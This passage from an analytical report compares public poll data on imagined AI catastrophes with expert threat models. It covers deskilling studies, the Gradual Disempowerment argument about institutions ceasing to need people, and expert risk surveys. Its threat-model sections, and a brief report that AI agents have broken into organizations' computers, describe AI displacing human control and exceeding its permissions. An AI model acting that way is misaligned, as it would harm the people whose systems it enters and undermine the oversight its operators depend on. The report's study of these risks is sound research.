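| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% | 15% | 17% |

Damage to relationships is the clearest example of a harm that people accept when a pollster suggests it but rarely raise themselves. Half of all adults expected AI to make people worse at forming relationships, but only 2% of those who saw high risks gave lost social connection as a reason. The name of Pew's broad category mentions both abilities and connections, which makes lost connection sound more common in the answers than it was.

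Newer Pew surveys have asked about jobs and about the technologies people associate with AI, but they don't show how these reasons have changed over time. *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) summarizes five years of Pew's work and still uses the June 2025 figure for overall concern. In that survey, 50% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The figure rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, then hardly changed.

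### Whether people mean catastrophe or decline

Pew asked about risks "for society as a whole", which covers anything from worse essays to the end of civilization, but a follow-up to a different question gives some idea of what people meant. Pew asked 421 people who had rated AI's *benefits* as low to give their main reason, and 32% said that it eroded abilities and connections, while only 7% mentioned control. "It makes us lazy" is as good a reason for calling AI not much use as for calling it risky, but someone who expected AI to ruin civilization would be less likely to give that as a reason for low benefits. This suggests that many people who mention lost ability are thinking of a decline rather than the end of civilization. The same may be true of many of the 62% in the ABC poll who saw a high risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI.

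How people plan to use AI also suggests decline more than disaster. In the Pew survey, 73% would let AI help with their daily activities at least a little, though only 13% would let it help a lot. They were much less willing to hand over important decisions. Among those asked, 60% wanted AI to play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. A majority (54%) said they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them. That was down from 63% a year earlier, but the drop was matched by a rise in "not sure" answers, and the share expecting to trust it stayed at 13%.

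Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a schoolteacher in her forties who lists curiosity, problem-solving, critical thinking and creativity as traits that AI is "slowly taking over from us". She wants adults who remember a world without AI to pass these traits on to children, so that children don't leave the hard part of learning to a machine. The table compares her answer with a full path to a loss of human control.

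| Step | In the teacher's answer? |
|---|---|
| Children let AI do the hard parts of learning | Yes |
| They grow up less curious and worse at solving problems | Yes |
| This happens to nearly everyone, including future engineers, judges and officials | Perhaps |
| Schools and employers fail to correct it | No, since she thinks adults can still teach these qualities |
| Organizations leave decisions to AI because no person can make or check them | No |
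| AI makes decisions that people would reject if they understood them | No |
| People find out and can't take the decisions back | No |

A careless coder could misread her words "taking over", because she describes AI taking over human traits, not governments or armies. Her worry is serious even without the missing steps, because a generation's inability to think for itself would be a great loss even if that generation lived in peace and comfort.

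A man in his sixties gave an answer closer to the second half of the table. He thought AI would move too fast for society to regulate it in time and could cause upheaval for everyone, but he didn't mention people becoming less able. Pew chose which answers to print, so these two can't show how often people connect lost ability with lost control.

### Whether people lose the skills they hand over

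Researchers can test the teacher's first two steps and the waterworks operators' loss of skill. The best-known study of experienced workers, by Budzyń and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centers introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, doctors used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

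Budzyń and colleagues compared only the examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop was six points, with a margin of error from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. One explanation is that the doctors had got used to waiting for the computer to point things out and looked less carefully without it.

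It may not be the right explanation. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The number of examinations also rose sharply, to 1,382 counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If lost skill were the only cause, the rate with AI should not have fallen below that earlier rate, unless the AI was no help at all. Busier clinics or healthier patients could explain both drops. The study justifies a proper trial, but it is weak evidence that AI made these doctors worse.

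Older research on pilots found that some skills last much better than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact, even though they rarely practiced it. They had more trouble keeping track of where the plane was, working out what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. So a pilot who can still land but doesn't notice that he needs to take over may be more realistic than the pilot in the usual story, who has forgotten how to land.

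The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers have run randomized experiments. Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practice math with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with no AI, but 17% lower in an exam taken without AI. Students with the hint-giving chatbot also did far better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably worse than those of students who had practiced with no AI.

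In early 2026, Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic reported a similar result for 52 programmers learning unfamiliar programming tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without one, and they weren't clearly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI system's work.

These results fit the teacher's worry better than the waterworks story. AI that does the work for learners can stop them from acquiring a skill at all, which matters more in the long run than experts losing theirs, because today's experts will retire anyway. But the students using the hint-giving chatbot learned as much as those without AI, so the damage depends on how people use the tool. All these studies looked at individuals, and none tested whether a hospital or an airline could go back to working without AI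 if it had to.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

The closest expert threat model starts from institutions and has little to do with skill. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why economies, cultures and governments mostly give people roughly what they want. Their argument has six premises:

1. These systems mostly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
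2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems are connected, so trouble in one spreads to the others.
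6. If enough of them drift away from what people want, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. A company loses business if it keeps people in charge of every decision and its competitors don't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its army worries about rivals that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much being needed protects them, because they have always been needed.

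One objection to the first two premises is that ordinary people already have little influence over large companies and bureaucracies, so AI would only continue an old trend. Defenders of the argument reply that even the most callous company has so far needed staff healthy and willing enough to turn up, which gives those staff bargaining power. Losing that power would be a real change, although it is hard to say how much of people's present influence comes from being needed and how much from laws and elections.

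#### Money

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. If AI did the work, wages would disappear, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version of this outcome, in which people grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks toward zero, and a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford food.

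The blog post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that someone has to own the AI. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and AI advisers can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. The post accepts that a few people could end up with most of the wealth, but argues that it would still belong to humans.

Defenders answer that owning things is much riskier for someone who can't work. A pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, he can't earn more. Everyone would depend on the state to protect their property. Ownership can also become a formality. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. This example has limits, because English kings lost their power through civil war, an execution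 and a revolution, which is much more like a violent takeover than a slow drift.

#### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the most harmful ideas have always had a natural limit, because a movement that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, a movement could outlast the people it destroyed. The researchers give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts ended up in the training data of later AI systems, and some other companies' models now take on the same personality with a little prompting.

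The critic answers that people would still be the audience. If they had money, most AI systems would have to produce things people liked. People who let AI entertainment ruin their lives would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well.

This assumes that people would still know what doing well looked like. Culture shapes what people want, and *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that a culture driven by AI might never feel like a loss, because people would come to want whatever it offered. That is possible, but it is very hard to find evidence for or against a loss nobody can notice. So far people do seem to notice. Half of the adults in Pew's survey expected AI to make relationships worse, and most of those with an opinion expected it to harm creativity.

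#### Government

Kulveit and colleagues share the worry that a state with no need for its citizens as workers or taxpayers has no reason to listen to them. They add that AI might draft and interpret so much of the law that citizens, and eventually politicians, couldn't follow it without AI's help.

The critic's strongest objection concerns the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If their AI systems were honest and did what they asked, these people would have plenty of warning before they lost control, and there are few enough of them to reach a deal. Ordinary citizens might well lose their influence, but a small elite would still rule. The critic guesses that everyone losing power, even with AI that does what its users intend, is about ten times less likely than either this concentration of power or a disaster caused by AI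 with the wrong goals. The critic calls the post very rough and gives no calculation for the factor of ten.

One reply is that people at the top of large organizations have less freedom than they seem to. A chief executive who refuses to automate may lose her job to someone who will, and an AI system that serves the company faithfully may not serve her interests. A leader might also accept a deal that keeps him rich and powerful for life and hands everything to AI afterward. These replies make it believable that some leaders would give up control, but they don't explain why all of them would. The critic is probably right that an elite would more likely keep power.

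#### Resistance

The fifth premise is that trouble spreads, but people can also push back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show every feedback making things worse and society sliding toward disaster without serious opposition. He thinks this is unlikely because people have historically interpreted new technologies, organized for or against them, and sometimes reversed a trend. But he also expects that conflict over AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

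Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, nobody starves, but the government no longer needs its citizens' taxes and they now depend on its money. This is a good argument against one remedy, but it doesn't show that every remedy fails in the same way, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can still intervene.

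The critic adds that a slow disaster gives people time to study it and respond, and that everyone would want to prevent it if they were all about to lose everything. But elections, strikes and a free press, which people would use to respond, are among the things that would be weakening. People might also do better with AI in charge of some decisions. The critic points out that refusing to hand those decisions over could be the bigger mistake if the AI were competent and pursued the same goals they did. The sixth premise is therefore weaker than it sounds, because people can stop making decisions and still get results they are happy with, at least as long as AI keeps serving them.

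### Less able and less needed

The public imagines the slow pathway as people becoming less able, while Kulveit and colleagues describe it as people becoming unnecessary, and either can happen without the other.

| | Employers and governments still need people | Employers and governments no longer need people |
|---|---|---|
| **People are as able as now** | Much like today | The expert argument applies in full, because AI does the work better or more cheaply |
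| **People are less able** | The teacher's worry comes true, but employers and governments have a reason to pay for training | Both happen, and people would find it hardest to recover |

People could lose their bargaining power to AI without losing any of their skills. Even if a perfect education system kept everyone as sharp as they are today, which would resolve the teacher's worry, a company would still choose an AI system over a sharp accountant if the AI did the same work for a hundredth of the price. Cave and his colleagues' survey included a fear closer to this one, that AI would make people obsolete.

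The two versions overlap when people become less able because they expect to be unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and companies stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation won't spend five years learning Japanese, so there will be fewer translators even if AI turns out to be worse at the job than she expected.

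*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests another link, through people who work with AI. Suppose a newspaper's editors gradually let AI decide which stories matter, and the paper ends up with priorities they wouldn't have chosen. If the paper is also cheaper and faster than papers without AI, it will drive them out of business. A loss of judgment in a few offices could in this way change what a whole country reads.

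The difference matters for remedies. The water company could have its operators set the chlorine by hand one day a month, which would keep up their skill and let them catch the system's mistakes. But practice days would cost money and give the company no new reason to employ the operators, so the practice days would probably last only as long as a regulator required them.

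## How imagined pathways differ between groups and countries

In the United States, Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do, and young adults worry more than older ones. These differences don't show that the groups picture different catastrophes.

Suppose 70% of women and 50% of men worry about AI, and 60% of the worried people in each group imagine it causing mass unemployment. A pollster who asks only about unemployment will find that 42% of women and 30% of men fear it. This gap arises only because more women worry about AI, though it could be mistaken for a difference in what women and men imagine. A gap that is much wider for one harm than for others is better evidence that the groups imagine different harms.

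### Democrats and Republicans

The October 2026 ABC poll asked people to rate five risks of AI, which allows a rough test of this kind. The Pulse of NH gives exact figures by party for three of the risks and for whether AI is bad for society overall.

| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% | 16 points |
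| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% | 13 points |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% | 30 points |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% | 16 points |

The gaps on extinction and decisions are about what one would expect if Democrats were more pessimistic about AI in general. Only the gap on inequality is clearly larger. Comparing odds, which is fairer when the percentages are at different levels, gives the same result. The odds of seeing a high risk of extinction are 0.67 for Democrats (40 to 60) and 0.32 for Republicans (24 to 76), a ratio of 2.1. The ratio is 1.9 for AI being bad for society, 1.7 for decisions and 3.5 for inequality.

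Even that gap probably reflects an older disagreement about inequality, and party differences over AI's effect on the environment may have a similar origin. In an Associated Press poll quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about that effect, compared with about four in ten Republicans. People in both parties seem to connect AI with problems they already cared about.

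Republicans may imagine a distinct pathway to catastrophe, in which China wins the race to build AI. According to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, they were more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries like China highly important. But they were not asked whether losing that race would be a catastrophe.

The 16-point gap on extinction is too large to be chance, although polls are much less precise about parts of a sample than about the whole. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n people is:

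margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

ABC asked some questions of only half its sample, about 1,270 people. If extinction was one of these questions and 30% of the people asked were Republicans, about 380 Republicans were asked it. The margin of error on their 24% is then 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 380), or 4.3 points. If the same number of Democrats were asked, the margin on their 40% is 4.9 points. The margin on the 16-point gap is √(4.3² + 4.9²), about 6.5 points, so the true gap is probably between 10 and 22 points.

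Splitting the Republicans into four age groups of 95 people would raise the margin of error to almost 9 points for each group. For the gap between two groups, it would be about 12 points, and newspapers often report smaller gaps.

### Risk and a pause in the Politico poll

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The firm asked how great the risk was of AI destroying humanity, and whether development should pause to reduce risks because AI was already "good enough" or continue for the sake of the benefits. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers to both questions by 2024 vote.

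| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 26% | 17% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 29% | 27% |
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Don't know whether to pause | 22% | 13% | 16% |

Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to think the end of humanity was almost certain. They differed mainly in the share who saw a "significant" risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. These totals are slightly lower than the sums of the rows, probably because of rounding.

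Since 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, at least 15% saw the risk but didn't want a pause. Some of them may have thought that a pause wouldn't work, or that China would ignore it.

The share of people in the poll who think AI could destroy humanity also depends on the meaning of "could". Politico described the 63% as people who say AI could destroy humanity one day, but another 15% saw a "very small" risk and presumably think it could happen too. Only 7% saw no risk at all.

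The history of the party gap suggests that people's worry about AI can change without their imagining a new kind of catastrophe. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Business Insider, 70% of Trump voters thought AI posed risks to civilization, compared with 60% of Biden voters. By September 2026 the numbers had swapped, though the exact symmetry is a coincidence, because the polls asked different questions and grouped people by their votes in different elections. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that in July 2023 three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten human existence, so the party gap seems to be fairly new.

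YouGov's figures by ideology suggest that liberals account for most of the change, since their concern rose after 2023 and conservatives' didn't. Voters listen to politicians they trust, and President Trump had called the warnings a hoax. That is a more likely explanation than liberals having come to imagine some new way for AI to kill everyone. Trump voters were also more likely than Harris voters to think that AI companies' staff were warning of disaster as a marketing trick.

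Democrats fear extinction from AI more often than Republicans do, but they have a lower opinion of its current abilities. In a poll by YouGov (2026), Republicans split almost evenly, with 43% saying AI reasons worse than people and 42% saying it reasons as well or better. Democrats were more likely to choose "worse". Doubts about AI's abilities therefore don't seem to explain why Republicans are less worried. Some Democrats may fear that an incompetent AI will be put in charge of something important, but the poll didn't include a question about this.

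### Men and women

The British free-text study has the best evidence on what different groups name unprompted, though it concerns human extinction from any cause. Elsey and Moss used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic, such as sex or age, relates to the odds of naming a cause when the others are held constant. Men were reliably more likely than women to name nuclear weapons and less likely to name climate change. They also tended to name AI more often, but the estimate was uncertain and there may be no difference.

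Men and women do differ in which threats they think of, but not necessarily in what they think AI would do. A man who typed "nuclear war" was probably thinking of a war started by presidents and generals rather than by AI. One sex difference may also partly explain the other, because a man who didn't name climate change had an answer space left for nuclear war.

Most of the evidence on attitudes to AI itself concerns worry. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that men were more positive about AI than women in all nine countries of one survey. It suggests this may be because women suffer most from deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) and AI-assisted harassment. If so, men and women would be picturing different harms. But researchers have found for decades that women rate many hazards, including nuclear power and pollution, as more dangerous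 than men do, so the gap may have little to do with AI in particular. An open-ended question could help settle this by showing whether women mention deepfakes more often than men.

### Age, education and income

In the ABC poll, 67% of adults under 50 saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. The figure for older adults must be about 56%, since 62% of all adults saw a high risk and a little over half of adults are under 50. This 11-point gap is about the same size as the age gap in general opinion of AI, which 65% of adults under 30 called bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over. Younger people therefore seem gloomier about AI overall, with no special fear of depending on it.

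The evidence on jobs is less consistent. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about AI cutting jobs. This matches Pew's June survey but not CBS News' May poll. Gallup found that age groups' views on AI and jobs had moved closer together since 2025. If opinion is shifting this fast, polls taken a few months apart may differ even if both are accurate.

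Age also made some difference in the British study, mostly for climate change, which older people were less likely to name. The regression coefficient was −0.07 for each extra five years of age, so the odds of naming it fall by about a quarter over twenty years. If a 45-year-old had a 58% chance of naming climate change, a similar 65-year-old would have a chance of about 51%. Elsey and Moss do not single out any age difference for AI.

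People with more education were more likely to name nuclear weapons, but not noticeably more or less likely to name AI. People who were neither white nor Asian named nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics less often than white people did, but tended to name AI more often.

Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. This surprised Elsey and Moss, because the party's 2024 manifesto hadn't raised concerns about AI. They suggest that Reform voters may have had room in their answers for AI because they seldom named climate change. The result may also be due to chance, since only about 130 people in the whole sample named AI. If the sample included 150 Reform voters, about 14 would name AI at the average rate, and six or seven more would make them seem about 50% more likely than average to name it.

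Richer Americans like AI more than poorer Americans do, but the two groups may picture the same harms. In the April 2026 Fox News poll, 54% of voters in households earning at least $100,000 had a favorable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters, while 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavorable view. A year earlier, in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), 59% of people in households earning less than $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Yet in the ABC poll, similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of greater inequality, and most people at every level saw a high risk that many jobs would disappear.

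### Six Western countries

Public First also asked Politico's questions in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, surveying 12,407 adults including the Americans. More than half of adults in all six countries, and nearly two-thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

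Support for a pause was lower and varied little. It was 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany, the lowest of the six. Spain had the most support for continuing, at 39.8%. With about 2,070 people per country, the margin of error on the gap between two countries is about three points, so Britain and Germany probably differ, but the 0.6-point gap between France and the United States is too small to show a difference.

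The Russian site 72news.ru mislabels the pause percentages as the shares of people who see a risk of AI destroying humanity. The same article reports that 17%, 20% and 26% of Americans chose the three highest levels of risk, a total of 63%, not 47.7%. A reader who saw only the country figures would underestimate how afraid the British are of AI.

Another difference between the reports may come from translation. The Greek article *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (topontiki.gr, 2026) reports that a "relative majority" wanted a pause, meaning more people than chose any other answer. Digi24's Romanian report says a majority did, though its own figures show no majority in Germany.

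Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American technology think tank, told Politico that the results fit the usual pattern of a technology panic, with little harm today and a lot of fear about the future. He noted that in every country except Spain, at least a third of people had rarely or never used AI, and he expects experience to calm them. Spain's support for continuing development fits his expectation, but it is only one country. But in the United States, frequent users in YouGov's April 2023 poll were much more concerned about extinction than people who never used AI. Young adults, who tend to use AI most, are also among its harshest critics.

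YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, another survey, covered nine countries and found people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States consistently more negative than people in five countries in continental Europe, which suggests that language or culture might matter. People in most of the nine expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, and were typically most negative about its effects on jobs, the news media and older people. People across these countries therefore seem to fear fairly similar things to different degrees. In the Politico poll, however, the French saw about as much risk to humanity as people in the English-speaking countries, so general negativity about AI and fear of extinction don't always go together.

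### Asia, Africa and Latin America

Researchers have done much less work on what people elsewhere imagine. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which 28.3% covered the United States and only 10.4% compared several countries. Its list of the eight most studied countries includes China, Japan, India and South Korea, but none in Africa or Latin America. The review used English search terms, so it probably missed some studies in other languages. Hardly any of the surveys and experiments it covered concerned artificial general intelligence (AI that could do nearly any intellectual task), the subject of many expert accounts of catastrophe.

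The large international surveys mostly measure concern. Public First's June 2026 poll included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Just over a third of people named AI among their top worries, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that it came ahead of immigration and energy security. The Seismic Foundation's survey, which also mostly measured concern, covered five countries, all Western.

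An older survey, published in 2021 by Kelley and colleagues, most of them at Google, got closer to people's own ideas. It covered 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. The researchers sorted people's feelings about AI into four themes, "exciting", "useful", "worrying" and "futuristic", and found that their balance varied by country. The themes describe feelings more than chains of events, and the survey predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

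The largest collection of answers in people's own words comes from Anthropic, which used AI to interview about 81,000 users of its chatbot Claude for a 2026 study. Interviews can reveal the pathway a person imagines, because the interviewer can ask what would happen next. But everyone in the study had chosen to use Claude and to take part. Someone who thinks AI will destroy humanity may well avoid it, and people in poor countries who use a chatbot aren't much like their neighbors who have never tried one. So the interviews are better evidence of what ideas people have than of how common each idea is.

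### Whether East Asians fear robots less

Many writers claim that people in East Asia, especially Japan, fear robots less than Westerners do. The usual explanation is that Japanese children grow up with stories about friendly robots, such as the comic-book hero Astro Boy, while Americans grow up with the Terminator. Some writers add that followers of Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, believe objects can have spirits, which makes a machine with a mind less disturbing.

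The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, suggests that expectations of harm from AI differ between regions. In 2019 Gallup asked people in 142 countries whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Only about one in ten East Asians expected mostly harm, compared with nearly half of people in North America and Latin America. The gap is far too wide to be due to chance. But most of the people in the East Asian total live in China, so the figure is weak evidence about Japan. The question also covers any effect of such machines, including job losses, and not just catastrophe.

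Studies of robots support the claim much less. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave a questionnaire on negative attitudes toward robots to 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Americans were the most positive, and Mexicans the most negative. About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample was not typical of the public, but this problem affected every country.

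MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared faculty at an American and a Japanese university, using a test that measures how quickly people pair words or pictures. The Japanese faculty had much more experience with robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, and both linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. This suggests that the image of the dangerous robot exists in Japan too, at least among professors, and it is more direct evidence than any opinion poll provides.

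South Koreans are unusually calm about AI. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, only 16% of them were more concerned than excited about it. The share was about 50% in the most worried countries, which include the United States, Italy and Australia, according to Tangermann's *Désabusé et Méfiant*. There is fairly good evidence that some East Asian publics worry less about AI, but only weak evidence that they fear robots less. None of these studies asked how a catastrophe would happen, so it is unknown whether these publics are less likely to picture an uprising.

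### Why countries are hard to compare

Translation could distort comparisons of imagined pathways even more than comparisons of how worried people are. The ordinary Chinese word for a chatbot, *liaotian jiqiren*, literally means "chatting robot". A Chinese respondent who writes that "robots" will ruin society may be thinking of a program with no body, but a researcher who translated the answer word for word would count it as an answer about physical robots. Similarly, the German *Katastrophe* is the everyday word for a disaster such as a flood, so a German could agree that AI might cause one while picturing something much smaller than an English speaker would.

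Pollsters also reach people in different ways. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries, including India and Brazil. Almost everyone in Germany is online, but an online sample in India leaves out much of the population, especially the rural poor. Pew's 2025 survey avoided that problem by phoning people in countries such as Japan, South Korea and Britain and visiting them at home in others, including India, Indonesia and Brazil. But people may be less willing to tell an interviewer in person than over the phone that they think robots will kill everyone. People in richer countries had also generally heard more about AI, and someone who has barely heard of it can't have much idea of how it could cause catastrophe.

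People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Some studies have found that Japanese and Chinese students choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans, who more often choose the ends. Pew's question had a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". If South Koreans are drawn to such answers, their 16% partly reflects how they answer surveys, and the results understate their excitement about AI as well as their concern.

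Researchers can partly correct for this by having everyone rate the same short story. Suppose people rate, from 0 to 10, how serious it would be if an AI agent shut down a power grid and caused thousands of deaths. If Koreans give it an average of 6 and Americans 9, a Korean's 6 for some other AI danger probably means about the same as an American's 9. The correction works only if people in both countries understand the story in the same way, and it may fail if, for example, Korean readers take "agent" to mean a spy.

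## How the public's pathways compare with expert threat models

Experts also disagree about AI catastrophe, so there is no single expert account to compare with the public's. They come closest to agreeing on which kinds of harm deserve attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of advanced AI into three categories. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations.

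The first family, malicious use, includes using AI for scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through the economy and society, and include job losses and weaker human judgment.

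The public worries about robots, nuclear weapons and surveillance, but none of the report's eight risk sections is devoted to any of them. The lack of a surveillance section is weak evidence of what experts think, because Bengio and colleagues deliberately left privacy and human rights to other assessments.

The experts judged from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems weren't yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. AI agents have since broken into other organizations' computers, although those break-ins were far from a permanent loss of control.

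### How 272 experts rated the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their minds. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round.

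The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, so each of the 24 risks was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took practical, affordable ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

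| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

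The five severity scores are almost identical, so their order means little. The categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from a person, the system's own goals or a fault. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under both.

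The one-in-five chance of catastrophe within five years includes events less extreme than the word "catastrophe" suggests. An event counted if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. By common estimates, Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. An expert who gave a high probability for cyberattacks may have been thinking of one very expensive attack.

The panel may also have been more worried than most experts. Some members nominated themselves, and all rated their own specialties. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. In one forecasting tournament they cite, participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

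Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert which three of the 24 risks worried them most. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by centralized power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of a shared reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so experts chose even the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict.

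Splitting false information into two narrow categories, "disinformation and influence" and "loss of a shared reality", may have kept it out of first place among experts. If experts' choices of the two were unrelated, about 39% chose at least one. Narrow categories also made war look less common than climate change in the British survey by Elsey and Moss.

### What AI researchers name without a list

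Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, only 3.4% concerned existential risk, and another 4.0% concerned keeping advanced AI under control or in line with human values.

The researchers' answers resemble the reasons Pew collected in 2025 from Americans who saw high risks in AI. The table shows the most similar codes side by side.

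| Subject | AI researchers | US adults who saw high risks |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, or AI taking over | 3.4% | 9% |
| Control of AI | 4.0% | 8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% | 9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 6% |
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 11% |
| Lost skills, dependence or laziness | 2.3% | 22% |

The second column leaves out the 43% of adults who didn't rate the risks as high, and Pew asked for reasons rather than the biggest worry. Even so, the public doesn't seem to name AI takeover much more often than researchers do. The clear difference is in lost skills. Some of that difference comes from Pew's earlier question about declining abilities, and some from the coding, because Karanam had separate codes for overuse of AI (3.3%) and uncritical use (3.0%). Adding both to the researchers' figure for lost skills would still leave it below 9%.

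The survey is weak evidence for the title's suggestion that researchers aren't concerned about existential risk, because someone who is most worried about fake news can also be worried about extinction. But the answers show that researchers seldom mention extinction first.

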